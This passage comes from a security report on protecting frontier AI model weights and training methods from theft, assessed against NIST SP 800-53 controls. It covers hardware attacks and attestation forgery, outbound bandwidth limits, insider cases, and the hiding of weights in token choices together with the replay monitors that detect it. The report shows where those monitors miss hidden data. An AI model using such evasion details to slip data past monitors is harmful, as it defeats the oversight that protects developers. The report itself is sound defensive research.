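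Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, can undo the chip's protections. *FAARM* (2025) discusses an attack called MOLE, in which malicious firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs could read memory that the GPU was supposed to protect. These GPUs are common in phones, so the attack matters most for models that run on the customer's device. *FAARM* proposes that the device's most privileged software check the firmware's authenticity before the GPU loads it.

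### Side channels and taps

A side channel reveals information through a program's effects on its surroundings, such as delays, power use or radio signals. For example, if two programs share a memory system, each runs slightly slower when the other is busy. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes such a channel between separate GPUs on the same host, so giving each customer a whole GPU doesn't necessarily prevent these leaks.

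Delays mostly show how much data a program moves and when. That can help an attacker guess the number and size of a model's layers, but recovering a trillion separate weights this way would be much harder. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that details of the messages between a CPU and a GPU can leak information even when confidential mode is on.

A tap on a link can reveal the weights themselves. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which researchers recorded the traffic on a PCIe connection and reconstructed a complete neural network without loss. The recording device only listened, so the GPU and its software worked normally. In the running example, a tap on one accelerator's connection would capture up to a tenth of the model while the service was starting. To get the rest, the attacker would have to tap the other connections or wait for the developer to move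 the remaining parts.

Encrypting the PCIe link defeats this attack. For servers without encryption, Jain and colleagues offer a software alternative that shuffles the weights within and between layers, scatters them around the accelerator's memory, and limits how much an eavesdropper can learn from PCIe traffic. The serving program keeps a record of the real order. Llama and Qwen models ran at nearly full speed in tests of the system. The researchers present it as a way to make theft harder rather than impossible, since anyone who controls the host could read the record.

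### Releasing the key only to approved code

Confidential computing protects weights from the host by creating a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the operating system can't read. The hardware can also sign a statement of exactly what code is running there, a process called attestation. Together, these let a developer run its model on another company's machines without giving that company the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works:

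1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The host loads the serving program into the isolated area, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program's code.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
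5. The program uses its private key to recover the weights' key, then decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.

If someone at the cloud company changes the program to also save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key service refuses the request. The host still delivers all the messages, but only in encrypted form.

The isolation has to cover the accelerator as well as the CPU. In the best design, the key to the weights goes straight to the accelerator, and the host never handles unencrypted weights. In a more common design, an isolated area on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use this design. An outside party checks a report from the CPU and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both pass. If an accelerator lacks these features, a developer can still attach it to an isolated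 area on the CPU, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted.

The location of the key service matters as much as the hardware. If it runs in the same cloud account as the model, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can change one rule and decrypt the weights without touching the accelerators. The developer could run the service on its own machine, but would then have to build it securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The developer could also put the service inside the isolated area, as RAND's two highest security levels effectively require, but this is difficult if that area has no permanent storage.

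Approvals also have to expire. If the developer finds a flaw in an old version of the serving program but forgets to remove that version's fingerprint from the key service, an attacker can load the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw.

Estimates of how much this protection slows models differ. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Jain and colleagues estimate about 10% to 20%, and they say most companies still run their models without the protection. Outsiders also have difficulty checking it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's system, found that many technical details were undocumented and most of the relevant software was closed. The researchers had to intercept messages between the system's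 components to learn how it worked.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

The procedure depends on the signature in step 3, which someone with access to a server can forge. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, in *TEE.fail*. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted data passing between the CPU and its memory. The equipment, mostly secondhand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000.

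The CPU encrypts memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats and match repeated values to known steps in a calculation. On a fully updated server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, the researchers worked out the secret attestation key by watching the processor create a signature. They also extracted signing keys from an isolated area on AMD's newer Zen 5 processors.

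With Intel's attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any program as if it were running in an isolated area. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running a chat interface for a language model with no protection. They didn't steal any model weights, but a dishonest cloud operator could use a false report in step 4 to get the key to the developer's weights and decrypt the file it already holds.

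In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used patterns in encrypted memory to extract model weights directly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes another physical attack, Battering RAM, which uses an interposer to make two memory addresses point to the same location and exploits the same deterministic encryption.

Neither Intel nor AMD promises to protect against someone who can open the server. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as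 of 2026.

The main defense so far is to check where the processor is. A key service can keep a list of individual processors that the developer knows are in secure buildings and refuse keys to all others. This stops a thief who buys a server and attacks it at home, but not a technician who attacks a listed server, so the developer has to trust the cloud company to guard its machines.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on attestation that needs no physical access. It used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The researchers ran their own code on the processor's security chip, then read the secret through flaws in the part that controls the chip's fuses. A developer could respond by removing Milan processors from its approved list.

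Accelerator memory is harder to tap than CPU memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the accelerator instead of in a slot, so an attacker would have to probe the package itself. But HBM holds the weights unencrypted, so an attacker who succeeded could read them directly.

### What the controls require

SP 800-53 has a relevant control for each of these leaks, but some of those controls are not in the High baseline. The last column shows whether current products can meet the requirement.

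| Leak | Control | In High? | Verdict | Can products meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data left in accelerator memory | SC-4, shared resources | Yes | Covered | Yes |
| Flaws in serving software | SI-2, flaw remediation | Yes | Covered | Yes |
| Host reads accelerator memory | SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | No | Needs tailoring | Partly |
| Tap on PCIe or NVLink | SC-8(1), encryption in transmission | Yes | Needs tailoring | Yes |
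| Timing side channel | SC-31, covert channel analysis | No | Not selected | Partly |
| Stray electromagnetic signals | PE-19, information leakage | No | Not selected | Yes |
| Unapproved code on an accelerator | SI-7(15), code authentication | Yes | Needs tailoring | Partly |
| Technician attaches a device | SR-9, tamper resistance | Yes | Needs tailoring | No |

SC-4 covers LeftoverLocals because it requires an organization to prevent unauthorized transfers of information through shared resources. It applies even before a patch exists. An organization with an AMD GPU in February 2024 could satisfy SI-2 by tracking the flaw and waiting for AMD, but to satisfy SC-4 it had to clear the memory itself or stop sharing the GPU. SC-4 also covers the attack in *GPUBreach*, since an organization can turn on ECC or give each user a separate GPU.

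NIST excludes covert channels from SC-4 and covers them in SC-31, which requires an organization to look for them and estimate how much data they could carry. The enhancement SC-31(2) requires reducing that amount. In a covert channel a program sends data on purpose, while a side channel leaks it by accident, but both use the same shared hardware, so a competent search for one should also find the other. A developer that wants this analysis has to add SC-31 itself, and the same is true of PE-19.

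SC-8(1) requires encryption to protect information "during transmission". NIST's examples are TLS and IPsec, which protect network traffic, so an assessor thinking of them may never ask about connections inside a server, such as PCIe and NVLink. The control only lets an organization choose between preventing disclosure and detecting changes, and has no field for specifying which links to cover. The developer therefore has to state in its security plan that transmission includes these connections.

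Whether SP 800-53 covers a physical attack depends on who the attacker is. A burglar must first get into the building, and PE-3, in the High baseline, requires control of the entrances, so that threat is "covered". A technician at a partner cloud is allowed to enter and to open the servers, so the developer must rely on SR-9. That control requires only "a tamper protection program" and has no parameters for the organization to fill in, so an organization could probably pass with sealed packaging and regular inspections. Neither would keep a technician from attaching an interposer during a repair.

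### The SL5 draft's requirements for accelerators

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most detailed attempt to apply these controls to accelerators. For SC-49, it requires hardware to separate the accelerator's secure environment from the host. The accelerator must control this separation itself, so that even a host administrator with full privileges can't turn it off.

For SC-8(1), Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on all links between accelerators. They also require that, when data arrives from outside, the accelerator cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything and finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Otherwise the host could read the unencrypted data.

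The draft's guidance for SR-9 extends tamper protection to every place where sensitive data is unencrypted, including the cores that do the arithmetic. An accelerator that detects tampering might erase its data in response. For acceptance testing under SR-5(2), the draft also has the buyer check a sample of new accelerators to confirm that their isolation and attestation work as described.

SI-7(15) changes the most. NIST requires an organization to authenticate software it selects before installing it. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to check all code before running it, including the small programs that each perform one mathematical operation. This may not be enough, because a compromised host could run approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might send a block to the host. The draft suggests having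 firmware enforce an approved sequence, or combining the operations into larger programs that the developer has checked as a whole.

Much of this is only guidance. The draft sets the parameters for SC-49 and SI-7(15), but SR-9 has no parameters to set, so the important point, that tamper protection must extend to the computing cores, is not part of the requirement. New control text could add it.

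### Written controls that no product meets

New text can't fix the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial accelerators, such as Blackwell, fall short of their requirements. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area on the CPU, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control them. The August 2026 benchmark of Blackwell still describes a CPU report and a GPU report that work together. This dependence is serious because, as *TEE.fail* shows, researchers who broke the CPU's attestation could then pass NVIDIA's checks as well. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent harmful combinations of approved operations.

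A developer could select SC-49, name the accelerator and host as the security domains to separate, and fail the assessment because it can't buy a chip that fully complies. Another NIST control wouldn't fix that. Blackwell can already encrypt NVLink traffic, but a developer may leave encryption off and still pass because nobody told the assessor to check. NIST could easily fix this by adding a sentence that requires the check.

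Closing the hardware gap will take years. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because manufacturers can't add these features afterward. Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024, is evidence that a better design is possible. It excludes the CPU from the parts that the developer has to trust, and its firmware checks the order of operations. The draft contains no evidence that anyone sells it.

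Until such chips exist, developers have to make up for the weaknesses of current chips by securing the building around them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities designed from the start to protect trained models against the most capable states, with strict partitions and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says developers could build these facilities now with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those limits would be hard to accept for a company that serves millions of customers and releases a new model every few months.

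## Limiting how fast weights can leave

An intruder who gets past a building's guards and a chip's isolation still has to send the weights, a very large file, somewhere else. The easiest route is a connection the developer has already approved.

### Theft through permitted traffic

Suppose a thief controls one of the servers that run the trillion-parameter model. The server has permission to send logs to a storage service outside the network, where an accomplice can read them. The thief cuts the 1-terabyte file into 100,000 pieces of 10 megabytes and adds one piece to the logs every minute. The accomplice has the whole model after 69 days.

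SC-7(5) doesn't stop this theft because it blocks only traffic that nobody has approved. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* lists the control in both the Moderate and High baselines. Stolen weights can also leave through covert channels or management networks, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

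Inspecting traffic contents catches only careless thieves. Inside the cluster, where ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up, a single 400-gigabit-per-second connection can carry the model in 20 seconds. A thief can move the weights to a quieter machine before any tool examines them. Traffic at the outer boundary is slower, but the thief can encrypt each piece first. Encrypted weights no longer match the original file's fingerprint, and they look like random numbers, as do encrypted backups and customer connections.

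The thief can also disguise the weights as text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple filters for a model's answers. One flags suspicious patterns such as long strings of digits, which a thief can avoid by turning numbers into words. The other uses a language model to flag text that is unusually hard to predict, so the thief has to choose words that sound natural.

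### What SC-7(10) requires

The closest match in SP 800-53 is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which also requires an organization to test its defenses. NIST suggests techniques such as enforcing strict data formats, looking for regular signals to an attacker's server, monitoring for hidden data, and disconnecting unneeded outside connections. Most of these depend on recognizing that something is wrong, and none limits how much data an approved connection can carry.

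The tests could easily miss a weakness to slow theft. A tester can learn in an afternoon whether the alarms catch a sudden theft by sending out a large dummy file, but needs weeks to learn whether they would catch a theft that takes 69 days.

NIST's High baseline omits SC-7(10), but FedRAMP's includes it. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, a compliance listing for FedRAMP, links the enhancement to 18 automated policies. One checks whether Amazon storage volumes are encrypted, which is sensible but doesn't restrict what a running server sends out.

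### The SL5 draft's outbound limit

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply SC-7(10) by limiting how much data can leave. In their design, staff do research on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models and run only signed, approved code. Data leaving an enclave must pass through hardware that can carry only a fixed number of bits per second.

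A thief who controls every computer in the enclave still can't raise that limit. The limit also works if nobody notices the theft or if the thief has encrypted or disguised the data. Monitoring is still useful because it may reveal the theft before it is complete.

Each enclave must be in a single building and can't have a network connection to another enclave. Staff carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. The outer network can cover several sites, but traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

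The design assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues say the organization needs other controls.

### Calculating the limit

The shortest possible time for a theft is easy to calculate:

Time in seconds = size of the file in bits ÷ outbound limit in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the time.

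| File | Size | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 8 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 51 years | 93 days | 9 days |
| 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 25 years | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 2-bit copy | 250 gigabytes | 13 years | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| Adapter | 1 gigabyte | 19 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

The slowest rate comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which calculates that a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take over three years to leave at that speed. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

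The developer has to set the limit low enough to protect the smallest copy worth stealing, but no practical limit is low enough to protect the adapter. For its theft to take a year, the limit would have to be about 250 bits, or roughly 32 characters, per second, and a single customer reading an answer as it appears could use all of that. The developer therefore has to protect the adapter with access controls.

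The limit also has to apply to the combined flow from every place that holds the model. If ten enclaves each have a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in 9 days. Rinberg and colleagues consider a case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, that theft would take 13 minutes.

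### Why a public service is harder

Suppose a service sends 10 million customers ten answers each a day, and each answer is 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes. It then sends out about 300 gigabytes of text a day. This is consistent with Rinberg and colleagues' statement that providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centers.

Sending 300 gigabytes evenly over a day requires 28 megabits per second. At that rate, the full model could leave in 3.3 days and the adapter in under 5 minutes. A limit of 1 megabit per second would let through 3.6 million answers a day, less than 4% of those customers requested. Compressing the text would help, but probably not enough to fit all the answers under that limit.

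In practice, the thief couldn't use all of the outgoing traffic without replacing every customer's answer. But the developer has to set the limit high enough for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night. Rinberg and colleagues' system keeps the thief from using much of that capacity by letting an answer leave only if it matches a recorded request. The thief then has to hide the weights inside answers.

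Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem because their network has no public users. They expect that automating AI research inside a laboratory will become a more valuable use of the best models than selling access to them. A limit of one megabit per second would allow each of 1,000 researchers 3,600 answers a day. AI agents that work around the clock could need more bandwidth, but the developer could run many of them inside the enclave.

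### Checking answers for hidden weights

A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a thief can hide data in the choice. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, a compromised server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account reads the answers and recovers the bits.

Rinberg and colleagues look for this by repeating the model's work. A server normally picks among likely tokens using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. Their system records all three along with the answer, and a separate trusted server repeats a random sample of requests. It can check all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, which is much faster than generating the answer again.

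Even an honest server's output may not match when it is recomputed, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server was to produce each token, and flag the unlikely ones. For a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method requires logs that the thief can't change and a checking server that the thief doesn't control, and it doesn't cover side channels.

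A thief who steals weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to be detected, so the monitor in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines evidence across many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and rises if suspicious mismatches become more common than they are when no weights are being stolen. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, model and serving software stay like those used to calibrate it.

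The researchers tested the monitor on four models with simulated sequences of 250 answers. When the thief didn't know the seeds, it detected every theft, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seeds can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied and mismatches are common even without theft. On one model with 30 billion weights, the monitor missed every such theft, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. On another with 32 billion, it caught them all, even though the thief hid slightly fewer bits per token.

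At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a large model would take far too long. If accomplices collected 3 million 500-word answers a day, about as many as Alibaba's distillation campaign collected on its busiest day, they would receive less than 8 megabytes of hidden data a day. At that rate, the full model would take about 360 years to steal. The adapter would take a little over four months, if the monitor still detected nothing after far more than 250 answers.

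An encryption key is much smaller than the weights, and a 256-bit key would fit in about 13 of those answers. Anyone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, such as an administrator at a partner cloud, could then decrypt it. No practical outbound limit would prevent this, which is a good reason to keep the key out of the serving program. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking answers can restrict this channel but can't remove it, because the server has to produce answers.

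SP 800-53's control enhancement SI-4(18) requires analysis of outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration, but no NIST baseline includes it. A developer could apply it where answers leave the inference servers and specify the replay check as the method. The verdict for weights hidden in answers is therefore "needs tailoring", although the replay check is still new.

### What Anthropic and RAND propose

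Anthropic has used outbound limits on a public service since May 2025, when it introduced "preliminary" ones as part of its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

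In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that its outbound limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The report gives no rate for the limits, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-states with novel attacks from the attackers that ASL-3 protections should stop. Anthropic described the limits the same way for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's next report, says the limits were still among ten listed controls in August. Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the outbound limits have a known weakness.

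In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to deploy isolated inference systems in the near future. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from the right weights. As part of that work, it now signs all internal token traffic cryptographically, and the signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

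RAND's design for secure inference data centers focuses more on keeping the thief away from the weights. Prompts enter through data diodes, which are one-way links that let nothing back out. Answers still have to leave, and a diode on the outbound link doesn't reduce how much a thief can send through it. RAND also proposes mathematical proofs that critical components and the protocols between partitions behave as specified, so that an intruder has fewer flaws to exploit.

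The two designs would work well together, because the specialized users RAND has in mind might need few enough answers to make a low outbound limit practical. SP 800-53 covers one-way hardware in AC-4(7), although no NIST baseline includes that enhancement. The catalog has no similar control on how much data a permitted link may carry.

### Objections to a fixed limit

Training across several sites is a serious problem for the SL5 design. In the usual method, each site calculates how to change every weight and shares the results with the others. For the trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, each exchange would be 2 terabytes and take 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the data on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day for some kinds of reinforcement learning, but they call this speculative and accept that distributed training may be infeasible.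 They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough instead. A developer that trains in one building avoids the problem because the traffic stays inside the enclave.

Some legitimate outputs are also too large. A trillion tokens of text for training another model would be about 4 terabytes, four times the size of the example model. Thiergart and colleagues recommend placing systems that need that much data inside the enclave. For other work, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, or sending only a research plan for less capable models to carry out. These solutions suit a laboratory but don't help a customer who has paid for an hour of video.

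The adversary in the SL5 draft can spend years on one operation, so a theft that takes 93 days is not slow enough. The developer would need a limit of about 21 kilobits per second to make stealing even the 2-bit copy take three years. That would still allow 76,000 answers of 500 words a day, which is enough for a laboratory of 1,000 people but perhaps not for their AI agents. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model may have lost its value by the time a slow theft is complete, but that applies more to its commercial value than to any dangerous abilities.

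Thiergart and colleagues also do not specify the limit. They tell organizations to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of the model and the expected attackers. A single published limit would not suit models of different sizes and would help attackers plan. But a developer could install a limit of 10 gigabits per second, which would let the full model leave in 13 minutes, and still claim to have a hardware-enforced limit.

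SC-7(10) gives an assessor little basis for objecting to a missing outbound limit, because its only blank is for how often to test. The SL5 draft puts that limit in its guidance, not in the text of the control. SC-31(2) has a blank for a maximum rate, but it applies to covert channels, and the thief's log connection is approved. The verdict for slow theft through permitted traffic is therefore "missing". Suitable equipment is easy to find, since any slow enough network link will enforce the limit.

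## Losing the knowledge of how a model was trained

Limiting the rate of outbound data protects weights because they are large. At 1 megabit per second, sending out the trillion-parameter model's weights would take 93 days, but sending a one-page description of how to train it, about 3 kilobytes, would take a fortieth of a second. A researcher could also memorize the page and take the information out without using the network.

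### What training insights include

Training insights are the methods, settings, code and experimental results that let someone train a comparable model. The example developer's insights include the architecture, such as how the layers connect, and the data recipe, which specifies what text to use, how to clean it and how much of each kind to include. They also include reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading; hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step; and the tens of thousands of lines of code that implement all of this.

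Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook. If a developer spent $1 million on each of 50 trial runs and 45 failed, a competitor with the list of failures could save up to $45 million and a good deal of time.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework for weights to this kind of knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found that an insight's security depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can detect it. The same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so protecting one form isn't enough. Valuable insights aren't necessarily harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

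### How insights leave a company

The simplest way to steal this knowledge is to copy files. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but research code and notes end up on laptops, in shared documents and in chat messages. An AI coding assistant with access to all the company's code may also suggest lines from a project that the user has no permission to open. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could exploit a flaw in GitHub's assistant to extract source code from private projects.

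Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of which also apply to weights. Five of the six new ones involve people or what they say and display: former employees, leading conversations, glances at a screen, surveillance from outside the building, and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

A spy can pose as a fellow researcher at a conference dinner and ask why a team gave up on a method. The question sounds like ordinary curiosity, and the person answering may not realize the answer is secret. Spies can also easily read information off screens. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around.

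The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit a former employee. But only one of the 20 had a background in AI research, and three specialized in human intelligence, so the ranking mostly reflects the views of security professionals.

Suppliers also learn a lot about how a model was trained. A company that builds reinforcement learning environments knows which skills the developer wants to improve, and a chat software vendor may store discussions among the developer's researchers. An intelligence service could set up a front company that offers consulting or investment as a pretext for asking technical questions.

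Developers reveal some insights in papers, talks and products. The first reasoning models showed competitors that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile, even though their developers kept the details secret. Competitors can learn more by distilling a model's reasoning or examining stolen weights.

### Why a method can be worth more than weights

Suppose a secret method cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of *k*. If the developer spends *C* on computing to train a model with the method, a competitor without it would have to spend *kC*. Stealing the weights saves a thief the whole *kC*, but only once. Stealing the method saves (*k* − 1)*C* on every model of that size, so after *n* models it has saved more than the weights if:

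*n* > *k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

With *k* = 3 and *C* = $100 million, the method overtakes the weights at the second model.

| Models trained | Saved by stealing the weights | Saved by stealing the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $300 million | $400 million |
| 5 | $300 million | $1 billion |

A thief who spends $100 million on each model gets results that would otherwise cost $300 million. A small improvement takes much longer to pay off. With *k* = 1.1, the thief would have to train 12 models before the method was worth more than the weights.

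Weights also become outdated quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Developers also increased the computing power behind their leading models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiplied effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) by about 15 each year. At that rate, a stolen model would be behind the leading one by a factor of about 15 after one year and 225 after two.

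A stolen method loses its value too, as competitors find the same method or a better one. If methods improve threefold a year, a method with *k* = 3 is worth about a year of progress. The threefold estimate is uncertain, though, and the same method would be worth 19 months if the true rate were twofold, or 8 months if it were fivefold.

Some researchers attribute most of the average improvement to a few big changes, such as the switch to the transformer architecture, which help large models much more than small ones. If they are right, a thief with little computing power would gain much less than a factor of three. The estimate also covers a period that ended before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

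Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The example suggests that a thief could save a lot by skipping the research, but it doesn't show that good methods make leading models cheap to develop.

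A training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them. A criminal group that wants to use a powerful model soon would do better to steal the weights. A rival developer or a large state has more to gain from the method.

### The theft of Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, stole documents about Google's systems for training AI models. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023 (VOA, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Prosecutors said the pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, and some of the allegedly stolen files were chip blueprints (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction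 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding avoided notice by pasting text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google discovered these uploads after learning, in late December 2023, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload.

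In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the trade secret convictions stand, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it.

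Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the engineer's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is right, it is worrying that Google, with its resources, did not notice the theft for so long. A trained spy would probably have been more careful than the engineer was about appearing at investor events.

### What the personnel controls require

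SP 800-53 has several controls for people with access to secrets. One of them, AC-6 (least privilege), limits users to the access their work requires. It also applies to programs that act for a user, so an AI coding assistant should have no more access than the person using it. But if the developer decides that every researcher needs to read every experiment, an assessor has little basis for objecting.

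PM-12 requires an insider threat program run by a team from several departments. NIST leaves program management controls like this one out of its baselines because they apply to a whole organization, not a single system. NIST notes in its discussion of PM-12 that signs of trouble at work, such as conflicts with colleagues, often precede insider crimes. Technical monitoring alone could miss these signs or an employee's second job.

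PS-6, also in the High baseline, requires people to sign agreements such as nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest agreements before they get access. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides staff into five sensitivity levels and adds obligations at the higher ones. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside employment. A company with such rules can act on an undisclosed second job before it finds any stolen files.

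PS-4, which covers employees who leave, requires the organization to disable their accounts, collect its property and hold an exit interview on topics it chooses. A developer could use the interview to go through the person's projects and say which parts are secret, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognize what is proprietary. PS-4 would have done little about Ding's main theft, because he had uploaded the documents months before he resigned.

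PS-7 extends personnel rules to outside companies. Suppliers must tell the developer when someone with a badge, credentials or system access leaves or changes jobs. A contractor who writes training tasks on the supplier's own computers may have none of these, so the developer might never hear that the contractor has joined a competitor.

SC-38, on operations security, fits the remaining routes best. It requires an organization to identify and protect information an adversary would want, for instance by limiting what suppliers learn. No baseline includes it. The only part it leaves organizations to fill in is the list of protective measures, where an AI developer could include a review of conference talks and job advertisements.

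| How an insight leaves | Control | In the High baseline? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee's account still works | PS-4 | Yes | Covered |
| A coding assistant reveals restricted code | AC-6 | Yes | Covered |
| An employee copies files they are allowed to read | PM-12 | No | Not selected |
| A supplier learns too much | PS-7, SC-38 | Only PS-7 | Needs tailoring |
| Staff reveal it in conversation, a talk or a paper | SC-38 | No | Needs tailoring |
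| A released product reveals it | None | No | Out of reach |
| A former employee remembers it | PS-4, PS-6 | Yes | Out of reach |

The same secret needs a different assessment when it is in a document than when it is in a researcher's memory. A developer can restrict a document, log who opens it and take back the laptop it is on. But once a researcher understands a method, the developer can only ask them not to use or disclose it.

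### What employment law allows

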